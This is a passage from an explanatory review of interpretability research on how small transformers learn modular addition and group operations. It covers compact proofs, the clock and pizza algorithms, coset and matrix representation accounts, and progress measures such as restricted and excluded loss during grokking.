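A bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for adding up worst cases, the 70.2% bound would have been 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation. But Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the explanation also matters. Among proofs of the same type, those that simplified the attention scores to a single pattern gave tighter bounds for networks where that pattern was more dominant.

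### Why small errors add up

The most serious obstacle was the accumulation of unexplained error. The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying several tables of weights. Simplifying the final product to its main pattern introduces only a small error. Simplifying each table separately takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for all the small errors reinforcing one another. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

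In practice the errors look like noise and mostly cancel. A proof that relied on this would need a reason why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short one. If they are right, someone could understand everything worth understanding about a network and still be unable to prove much about it.

Yip and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem when they used their integral to bound the error of the MLP layer. The curve that the rectangles approximate never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase it can differ from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2x. Adding these maximum differences gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c and takes only one pass over the neurons to calculate. Including the small deviations from exact phase doubling, the bound was 48 to 70% of the integral's average size.

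Any error bound below 100% is informative, because a network that ignored the integral could do no better than 100%. But the actual error was only 3 to 5%. The calculation does not account for the partial cancellation of errors when rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse in the next. It also omits some smaller contributions, including those from the layer's constant offsets and the bypass around it. It therefore supports the explanation of the MLP layer but does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

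### Using proofs to compare explanations

Compact proofs are most informative when researchers disagree about the same network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects, the S5 task from the first grokking experiments. They concluded that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and concluded that its neurons sort the rearrangements into classes (cosets), such as all those that move a given object to a given place.

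Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons but had missed how the neurons fit together. In their account, the network learns a small set of points, for example five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of the objects shuffles the points in the same way. Every neuron handles one pair of points. They turned this explanation into a proof as follows:

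1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer's logit is ahead of the others in the idealised network. Its symmetry makes this lead the same for all 14,400 inputs, so a single run is enough.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones on each input. If the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must get that input right.

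The researchers tested the proof on 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of the networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. Without the failures, they would have had little reason to look for these departures, since every network had perfect accuracy and showed the properties that the two earlier groups had reported.

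A proof based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it may seem, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal description into a proof themselves, and they accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A bad bound may only mean that nobody has found the right proof, though a good one is strong evidence for an explanation.

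They argue that the reverse holds for ablations and similar interventions. They took a network for which the coset explanation could not be true and repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support that explanation. The results pointed in the same direction as before. An intervention can therefore refute an explanation more convincingly than it can confirm one. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) addresses the more general question of what a finite number of experiments can certify about how a network computes.

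### Checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, take a different approach, borrowed from methods for analysing computer programs. They write the explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network and require the two to agree throughout. The comparison needs a translation from the network's activity into the program's quantities, and another one back. Their four main requirements, which they call axioms, combine two choices:

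| | Test one step at a time | Test all steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the internal results | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Put the program's result into the network and compare the final answers | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

For each requirement, they estimate the error rate ε, the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Testing several steps together matters because errors that are harmless in a single step can accumulate. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' evidence resembles the one-step tests in the left column and includes nothing equivalent to the tests in the right column.

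The clock account passed all four tests. Palumbo and colleagues divided it into encoding the numbers as angles, computing the coordinates of the summed angle, and choosing the answer with the highest score. They report an ε of 0.000335, a cautious upper estimate that corresponds to no disagreements on roughly 8,900 inputs.

This perfect result depends on what counts as agreement. The summed angle's coordinates are continuous numbers that never match exactly, so the researchers treated two sets of coordinates as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the coordinates to one decimal place, ε for this step rose to 1, meaning the network and the program disagreed on essentially every input. This is not very surprising, because a formula that explains 95% of the variance of a wave running between −1 and 1 is still typically off by about 0.16, and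 ten such coordinates all have to round to the same values. The clock account describes the angles well enough to get every answer right, but not the layer's actual numbers to one decimal place. The first comparison does not detect this mismatch because it ignores differences that have no later effect.

Another of their examples shows why internal comparisons matter. They trained a transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be made true, a problem called 2-SAT. They then described its neurons in two ways, first as simple lists of the variable settings each neuron detects and then as more elaborate decision trees. The lists disagreed with the neurons on 31% of formulas, and the trees on 18%. On final answers, however, the lists had the lower error rate, 0.3% compared with 1.3% for the trees. Someone who checked only the answers would therefore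 have chosen the description that matched the network's internal activity less well.

### Is running every input enough?

For certifying a small network, running every possible input works better than a compact proof. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it showed that all 100 networks were perfectly accurate, taking about two seconds for each, whereas the proof guaranteed an average accuracy of only 50.4%.

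Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, answer that a complete record of a network's computation is a valid explanation but a poor one. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs, so he has a stake in the method they favour. They compare explanations using criteria from the philosophy of science and consider three especially important:

- **Simplicity:** the explanation is much shorter than what it explains.
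- **Fruitfulness:** it correctly predicts things that nobody used in constructing it.
- **Being hard to vary:** changing a part of it spoils its predictions, so none of its parts is arbitrary.

The full record accurately describes real causes inside the network, but it is as complicated as the network itself, treats every input as a separate case and predicts nothing new.

For modular addition with p = 113, the clock formula condenses most of the complete table of logits into five frequencies and five strengths. A table for one network also gives no information about another, whereas the integral gave Yip and colleagues a definite relationship between input and output phases to look for in 150 other networks, and they could count how many had it. The table also contains only answers, so it cannot distinguish between two networks that reach the same answers by different procedures.

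The reply is convincing about the aim of explanation, but it relies on simplicity, for which Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge the field has no agreed measure. One can count the things an explanation refers to, measure the length of its description, or look for the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Compact proofs instead use the amount of computation required, which is easy to measure but may not match what a person finds simple.

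Proofs that need less computation would be useful in practice for models with too many possible inputs to list, but results for such models are still modest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees for circuits that software finds automatically. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is an additional network that learns to describe a model's activity across many layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers derived a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof and tried it on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories.

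The resulting bounds were informative within a single MLP layer, but they were looser when several features acted on the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, these crosscoders retained 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for ordinary crosscoders.

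For the model as a whole, the bounds were vacuous. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error after layer l, and $K_l$ is the most by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error in layer } l$$

If each layer could double a difference, an error in the first layer could grow 1,024-fold after ten more layers. Gross and colleagues encountered this problem when multiplying a few tables of weights in a one-layer network, and every additional layer makes it worse.

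## One task, several learned algorithms

An explanation that is complete for one network can be wrong for another that has learned the same task. Zhong and colleagues showed this by taking the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied and making one change, fixing the attention so that a and b always counted equally. They then trained the network to add modulo 59. Its embedding still arranged the numbers on circles, and it learned to answer every pair correctly. But constant attention cannot do any of the multiplying that the clock algorithm needs, and the network used the pizza algorithm instead.

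### Averaging two points

A clock face illustrates the idea. The midpoint of the straight line between 1 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to 3, and their sum, 6, is twice 3. The numbers 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is also 6 on a clock. Their midpoint lies towards 9, which is half of 18 and directly opposite 3. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line between 3 and 9, and each of the other answers has its own line through the centre. To add two numbers, the network only has to work out which line their midpoint is on. The areas closest to each line are shaped like slices of pizza.

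For a circle with frequency k, and $w = 2\pi k/59$, the procedure has four steps.

1. The embedding places a and b on the circle at the angles $wa$ and $wb$, as in the clock algorithm.
2. The attention layer averages the two points, which puts the midpoint at half the angle of a + b or directly opposite.

3. The MLP layer doubles the midpoint's angle, which Yip and colleagues later explained with their integral.
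4. The output weights compare the doubled angle with the angle of each possible answer c:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the clock algorithm's score. The distance is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they are directly opposite each other. It is the same for every c, so it does not change which answer has the highest logit on that circle, but it can shrink all the logits until the right answer's logit is barely higher than the others. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10, so the network cannot use the midpoints to distinguish the pairs.

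With an odd modulus, two points can be nearly opposite but never exactly. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined relied mainly on three circles, with k = 17, 3 and 44. On the first, any two numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite, and the factor is only 0.027. For the same numbers, the factors on the other two circles are 0.53 and 0.34, so if all three circles count equally, the right answer still scores 0.90, compared with 3 when a and b are equal. The other circles therefore compensate where one is weak. When the researchers kept only one circle in the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero for certain differences between a and b. With all three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, or 99.7% according to another passage in the paper.

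The network also had a more specific repair, because each main circle had a partner in the embedding with twice its frequency. The partner can supply the correction that Yip and colleagues later found in their neurons. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together, so pairs that fail on the main circle have midpoints far from the centre on the partner. These midpoints already lie in the direction of the whole sum, so the MLP layer does not need to double their angle. For two numbers that differ by 26, the correction has a strength of 0.999, compared with 0.027 for the main circle. For numbers close together, the correction works against the right answer, but the main circle is strong for those pairs. With all six circles, the network made no mistakes. The three partners alone gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the partners mattered more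 early in training, before weight decay shrank them.

### Telling the clock from the pizza

If a network uses only the average of a and b, a small shift in the point for a has the same effect on the logits as the same shift in the point for b. In the clock algorithm, the effect of shifting one point depends on where the other is, so the two effects generally differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely the two effects agree, which they called gradient symmetry. It was 99.4% in the network with constant attention and 33.4% in one with ordinary, learned attention.

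This measurement rules out the clock algorithm in the first network but is much weaker evidence for the pizza algorithm, because constant attention forces a network to treat a and b almost alike, whatever its MLP layer does afterwards. For positive evidence, the researchers tested whether the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. They divided the logit's typical spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. A ratio near 0 means the difference determines the logit, and a ratio near 1 means the difference hardly matters. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with learned attention.

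They also fitted both formulas to the logits of the constant-attention network, keeping one circle at a time. On each of the three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The two formulas overlap so much that the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the logits followed the pizza formula exactly, so the 75% does not mean that three-quarters of the network's computation followed the clock algorithm.

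This seems to conflict with the constant-attention network of Yip and colleagues, whose logits fitted the clock formula better. The likely reason is that they fitted the logits of the whole network, whereas keeping a single circle removes the partner circle that fills in the weak spots of the pizza pattern. A network that averages its inputs can therefore have clock-like logits, so the logits of a whole network are a poor guide to how it computes them.

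### Between constant and learned attention

To find out what decides between the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two types of attention. They set an attention rate α between 0 and 1 and replaced the learned attention M with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where J gives every position the same weight. At α = 0 attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is fully learned. Among one-layer transformers with random values of α, those with low values mostly behaved like the pizza and those with high values like the clock, with a fairly sharp switch in between.

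The switch came at a higher α in wider networks. The researchers attribute this to the MLP layer, which gains capacity with width, while each attention share is a single number at any width. They also suggest that networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

These results cover only networks with perfect accuracy and almost perfectly circular embeddings. Circular embeddings appeared in 34% of the one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the rest, the embeddings formed lines or looping curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later study. Some of the excluded networks may have had messier circles, because the threshold was strict and required the main patterns in the embedding to match pure waves at 99.5%. Still, nobody has shown that most of the networks in this experiment used either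 algorithm.

### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the distinction disappears once one looks at what the neurons receive. They group the neurons by frequency and treat each neuron's input as one wave in a plus one wave in b:

$$\cos(wa+\phi^L)+\cos(wb+\phi^R)$$

The two phases, $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$, set where each wave peaks. If they are equal, with a common value φ, the input becomes

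$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

The input to the group of neurons then depends on only two numbers, the coordinates of the midpoint multiplied by two. These fill a disc when plotted for all pairs, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are unrelated, the input depends on all four coordinates, two for a and two for b, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock algorithm would instead give the neurons the angle of a + b, which would put all the pairs on the rim of a circle, but inputs of this form cannot produce that rim.

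The researchers tested this on two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each supposed type. In both, a flat disc accounted for over 99% of the variance in the input to a group of neurons. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. With both constant and learned attention, the strongest responses clustered where a and b were equal. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, these two types of network were about 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 away from a third type, which has no attention and receives a and b side by side. The neurons in that third type formed a torus. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

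The evidence about the neurons' inputs is strong, but it does not establish that the networks run the same algorithm. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the gradient symmetry test on every combination of a, b and c, the networks with constant and learned attention were 0.775 apart. They label this a very strong difference in their table but describe it as small in the text. They also found that some neurons in networks with learned attention receive a wave in a + b as well, because attention does a little of the multiplying. They trained on 90% of the pairs, a far larger share than Nanda and colleagues used when they saw delayed generalisation, so their networks may not be typical of those that generalise late.

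The original p = 113 network, which led to the clock account, appears to have been a hybrid of the clock and pizza algorithms. Its attention layer did some of the multiplying at two of the five key frequencies, as the clock algorithm requires, but the ReLU neurons did all of it at the other three, as in the pizza algorithm.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza by the pattern in its logits and deliberately leave open which circuit produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify networks by the shape of the input to their neurons. Under the second definition, a network that averages its inputs and then corrects the weak spots is a pizza, even though its logits can look like a clock's.

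### Remainders and approximate cosets

Much of the same team had earlier proposed a description that covers both algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem lets you replace one large modular sum with several small ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. Suppose the remainder is 3 after dividing by 7 and 10 after dividing by 13. The first condition fits 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second fits 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10. Each list is a coset, a class of numbers that share a remainder.

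A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so there are no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosen the definition. For example, suppose a neuron follows the wave with k = 11. Modulo 66, this wave repeats exactly every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, which form an exact coset. Modulo 67, the wave only nearly repeats every six numbers. It is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.982 at 12 and 0.961 at 18. The neuron responds almost equally to these numbers, so they form an approximate coset. In the earlier sum of 50 and 80, the answers 17, 25 and 33 had nearly equal scores at k = 14 for the same reason, with steps of 8 instead of 6. Each frequency groups the answers differently, and only the correct answer is near the middle of the favoured group every time.

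McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. For modulus n and m randomly chosen frequencies of equal strength, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the formula requires four frequencies for at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. For a modulus of one million, it requires only twelve. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

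This account is too easy to vary by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard. The researchers remark that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the account fits any network built from sinusoids. It is true of both the clock and pizza algorithms, but it leaves out how either gets from a and b to a + b, which is where they might differ.

The account makes some predictions that could have failed, including the logarithmic growth and a preference for exact cosets where the modulus provides them. With modulus 66, every type of network showed that preference. Networks with composite moduli often learned one frequency with exact cosets alongside others without them, and the neurons behaved much the same in both cases. McCracken and colleagues had originally expected these networks to use the exact theorem. They also cannot explain why one-layer networks without a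 trainable embedding learn all the available frequencies, while adding an embedding or a second layer cuts the number to a handful.

The number of frequencies can also change within a single run. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53 and searched for a small set of directions in their activity that was sufficient for the task. Schiffman then fitted a rule for how the activity changes when the sum goes up by one, without assuming that circles were involved. Once the networks generalised, the rule consisted of rotations, though each network had a different set of rotations.

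Schiffman then continued training to epoch 20,000. The number of rotations rose towards all 26 possible when weight decay stayed on, but remained low when it was switched off after the networks had generalised. Schiffman explains this by saying that spreading the work over many frequencies gives the same lead with smaller weights overall. The number of directions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but the number that had to be removed to break the network rose sharply. An ablation can therefore give different results on the same network depending on when training stops, even though the network still computes with rotations. Only three networks support this, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

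### Multiplication and the choice of transform

The tool researchers use can also make one algorithm look like two. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. Their networks for addition used a few frequencies, as expected, while those for multiplication used all of them about equally, mostly as cosines. They did not try to write down the procedure for multiplication, but it appeared to need something quite different from the clock.

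The apparent difference disappeared in June 2026, when Nguyen relisted the numbers by exponent. For example, 9 × 27 = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. Written as powers of 3, this is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. In order of exponent, the numbers begin 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51, 40. A wave that is smooth along this list jumps around when the numbers are in their usual order, and describing the jumps takes nearly every ordinary frequency.

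Nguyen measured the difference with the Gini coefficient, which here is 0 if the embedding contains all frequencies equally and close to 1 if a few dominate. It was 0.07 in the usual order and 0.58 in the order of exponents. The pattern also appeared with ten primes between 59 and 113, each with four to seven key frequencies.

Furuta and colleagues had already found a hint of this. They took a network trained on one operation, froze everything except the embedding and the final output table, and trained those two parts on another operation. The frozen inner weights from multiplication made addition easier to learn, and vice versa, but frozen embeddings did not transfer between the two. This is expected if both operations use the same computation on circles with different labels. The transfer test is not reliable by itself, though, because inner weights from subtraction did not even help a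 new network learn subtraction.

Nguyen reported no ablations, but removing one of the four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) could test the account. The exponents add modulo 112, and raising an exponent by 56 turns an answer c into 113 − c. The waves at 2, 8 and 56 repeat after a shift of 56, so only the wave at k = 47 differs between c and 113 − c. If the network works as a clock on the exponents, removing k = 47 from its logits should leave it unable to distinguish these two answers on nearly every problem, while the other 110 should still score lower.

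### Matrices or cosets

A more lasting disagreement concerns networks that combine rearrangements of objects. The order of the rearrangements matters. With three objects, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in the reverse order. Adding angles cannot reproduce this, because addition gives the same result in any order. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use matrices instead.

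Their account relies on representations, a term from mathematics for a way of assigning a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the proposed procedure is:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the embeddings.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined rearrangement.
3. For each possible answer c, calculate the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab\,c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes c.

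If c is correct, undoing it leaves everything where it started, so the matrix is the identity, which has the largest trace. For modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues tested the account on a network with one hidden layer that combines the 120 rearrangements of five objects. The network used two representations. One is +1 or −1, depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only the part they explained lowered the test loss by 70%. The embeddings had 17 independent patterns out of a possible 120, matching the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus one sign.

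In the coset account of Stander and colleagues, neurons recognise where an object ends up. This sounds very different, but it can predict the same logits. The trace of a standard matrix equals the number of objects the rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. The score in step 3 therefore counts how many objects c puts in the same place as the correct answer. A network using cosets could get the same count by finding where each object ends up and adding one point to every answer that puts it there.

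The count is five for the correct answer and three for the closest wrong answers. Each of those wrong answers differs from the correct one by a single swap, so the +1 or −1 representation lowers their logits. Chughtai and colleagues present the good fit between the logits and the representations as direct confirmation, but this fit cannot distinguish the matrix explanation from the coset one, which requires evidence about what the neurons compute.

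The points in Wu and colleagues' later account explain how both groups could have seen real patterns. The matrices of the standard representation shuffle five of these points just as the rearrangements shuffle the five objects, so a network that stores the points' positions will contain the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues found. Knowing where a rearrangement sends a particular point is also the same as knowing which coset the rearrangement belongs to. However, the failed proofs showed that some networks don't fit this account.

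The representation account also bears on whether one network can stand in for others. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which networks share general principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Their evidence favoured the weak version. Across random starts and settings, the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. In the main run, the +1 or −1 representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000. To follow a solution as it forms, a researcher therefore has to know which solution that network will learn.

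## Measuring the hidden solution while the network trains

Once researchers know how a trained network adds, they can look for the same computation forming in checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. This makes sense only if a network can improve internally while its accuracy stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed that such "hidden progress" happens on an even simpler task.

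### Progress behind a flat curve

In the sparse parity task, the network receives n bits, each +1 or −1, and has to output the product of k of them. Nothing in the data marks which k bits matter. Every training step used fresh random examples, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. Even so, the error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly.

Experiments by Barak and colleagues suggest that training does not find the right bits by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but this never happened in a million runs. Runs with the same initial weights also finished at similar times, even when they were trained on different examples. Widening the network should have sped up a random search, as adding searchers would, but beyond a certain width it made no difference.

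They showed instead that training can favour the right weights from the first step. For example, a single ReLU neuron might have five input bits, two of which matter, and weights that all start at 1. On average, the first step raises each relevant weight by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers each of the others by 0.0625 times the learning rate. With more bits this difference shrinks, roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, where $n$ is the number of input bits and $k$ is the number that matter, so each step contributes very little.

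A simplified network that they could analyse exactly shows how steady growth can produce a sudden jump. It multiplies k weighted sums, each covering its own group of bits with one relevant bit per group, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. For k = 3, with all weights starting at 1, this gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The relevant weights take until t = 0.5 to double, but they reach 100 by t = 0.99. If each group has 100 bits, a relevant weight then outweighs the other 99 together, and the network stops making mistakes. Barak and colleagues proved that as the groups get larger, the error stays at 49% or more for almost all the time before success.

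They defined a progress measure as a number computed from the state of training, such as the weights, that predicts how much longer the network needs to train. Their main example was the largest change in any weight since the start, which grew during the plateau and could be computed without knowing which bits mattered.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition, but they based their two main measures on the algorithm that the fully trained network had learned. They calculated these measures at each checkpoint as follows.

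1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs and record the logit $z_c(a,b)$ of every answer c.
2. Apply a Fourier transform over a and b, and sort the resulting waves into three parts:

$$z_c(a,b) = m_c + \sum_{k \in K} s_c^{(k)}(a,b) + r_c(a,b)$$

Here $m_c$ is a constant, $K$ is the set of five key frequencies in the finished network, $s_c^{(k)}$ contains the waves that make up $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, and $r_c$ is everything else.

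3. For the restricted loss, discard $r_c$ and compute the loss from what remains.
4. For the excluded loss, discard the key frequencies instead, keep $m_c$ and $r_c$, and compute the loss on the training pairs only.

The key part consists of the 20 components that stand out in the finished network's logits. In a network that has only memorised its training pairs, nothing makes these components larger than the others, and the irregular logits contain a little of every wave. The 20 are about 0.16% of all the components, so removing them hardly affects the memorised answers, and keeping only them destroys nearly all of those answers. In a network that adds angles, the same 20 components determine the answer.

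| What the network has learned | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training examples | Low | High | High | Low |
| Only the general algorithm | Low | Low | Low | High |

The two measures are most useful when a network has both memorised training examples and learned some of the general algorithm. The training loss is then low whichever part produces the answers. The test loss can stay high even if the general algorithm is already working, because the memorised part adds irregular values to the logits for unseen pairs. The restricted loss filters out most of that interference. The excluded loss measures how well the network could answer its training examples without the general algorithm.

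### From memorisation to cleanup

Nanda and colleagues computed both losses throughout the 40,000 epochs of their main p = 113 run and divided the first 14,000 epochs into three phases.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat and still high | Drops suddenly |
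| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |

In the first phase, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is learning its examples without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, the ordinary losses barely change for 8,000 epochs, while the excluded loss rises because the network's answers to the training examples depend increasingly on the key frequencies. The restricted loss falls, since those frequencies alone are giving better answers.

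Test loss drops suddenly only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. By the time test accuracy jumps, much of the general algorithm has been in place for thousands of epochs.

Nanda and colleagues go further and describe the circuit as complete before cleanup begins. Their curves support this less clearly, because the restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup and its slope changes just as the test loss begins to drop. The general solution therefore seems to keep improving while the memorised one disappears.

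The jump in accuracy is real and does not come from the way accuracy is scored. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, discusses the argument that some abilities seem to appear suddenly only because exact-match scoring gives no credit for a near miss. Here, the test loss also drops suddenly, even though it reflects partial improvement.

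### Chosen in hindsight

Nobody could have calculated these two losses during the run, because the set K comes from the finished network. Networks with different random starts settle on different frequencies, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five out of 56. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers using progress measures usually analyse the finished mechanism first and then apply the measure to saved checkpoints.

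Because researchers choose the frequencies after training, picking those the finished network relies on, the restricted loss is bound to end low and the excluded loss is bound to end high. This choice does not determine when the losses begin to change. Both could have stayed flat until the test loss dropped, but they began to move thousands of epochs earlier, so the evidence that the algorithm forms early does not depend on how the frequencies were chosen.

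Even the final set of frequencies may depend on when training ends, as the number of rotations did in Schiffman's networks. A restricted loss based on the frequencies at one checkpoint could therefore miss some frequencies present at a later one.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that depend less on already knowing the solution. The Gini coefficient of the frequencies in the embedding and output weights rose sharply only during cleanup, so it would have given little warning of the jump. The sum of all squared weights, which can be computed without knowing the solution, fell smoothly during circuit formation and faster during cleanup. But weight decay can shrink weights for many reasons, so a falling total does not show what the network is learning.

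Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that an observer could not have used any of these curves to predict when the jump would come. The restricted loss moves in a known direction, but the value at which generalisation should occur is unknown. Barak and colleagues' definition of a progress measure requires it to predict the time remaining, and restricted and excluded loss have not yet been shown to do so.

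### Earlier does not mean causal

A quantity can change before test accuracy jumps without helping to cause the jump, for instance because weight decay affects both. One way to test whether it does help is to intervene on the quantity and see whether its relationship to test accuracy still holds.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the overall size of the weights to forecast generalisation in a study of 466 runs, in which networks learned to do modular arithmetic or recognise handwritten digits. In the ordinary digit runs, weight size usefully predicted when generalisation would occur. In other runs, the experimenter held the weights at a size where ordinary networks never generalised, or changed what the networks represented. Some of these networks generalised anyway, and the median advance warning from weight size fell to zero training steps.

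The ablations also do not show that the gradual growth of the key frequencies caused the jump, because they were done on the addition network after training. Testing this would require speeding up or blocking that growth during training, without changing anything else, and checking whether the jump moves. Changing the weight decay or the amount of data, as Nanda and colleagues did, affects both the memorised and general solutions.

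A cleaner experiment of this type used small language models to study induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head helps the model predict "B". It normally depends on another head, in an earlier layer, that records which word came before each position. As Barez and colleagues recount, Olsson and colleagues (2022) built this first step into the attention calculation, so a single layer was enough. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. The experimenters changed how easily the mechanism could form, and the ability changed too, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than the order in which two curves change.

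### Measuring at the moment of the jump

Other studies describe the general solution by the complexity of the network's internal representation. Truong (2026) audited this practice in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* and found that the complexity measured when test accuracy jumps can be far from the value it later settles at.

The main measure in the audit is the effective rank of the embedding, which estimates how many independent directions the embedding uses. If $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the i-th direction,

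$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

When m directions are equally strong and the rest have zero strength, the effective rank is exactly m. An embedding made of five equally strong circles would have an effective rank of 10, because each circle needs two directions.

Truong trained two-layer networks without attention to add or multiply modulo 59. In each run, Truong kept the overall size of the weights at a fixed multiple of the size at which an unrestricted network generalises. Truong defined the jump as the point where test accuracy reached 90%, and continued training long after it, to step 200,000. At the jump, the effective rank was typically three to five times its settled value, with a median of 3.3 times. It settled about 17,000 to 18,000 steps later, roughly as many steps as the network had taken to generalise.

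A comparison between two settings for addition shows how misleading the early reading can be:

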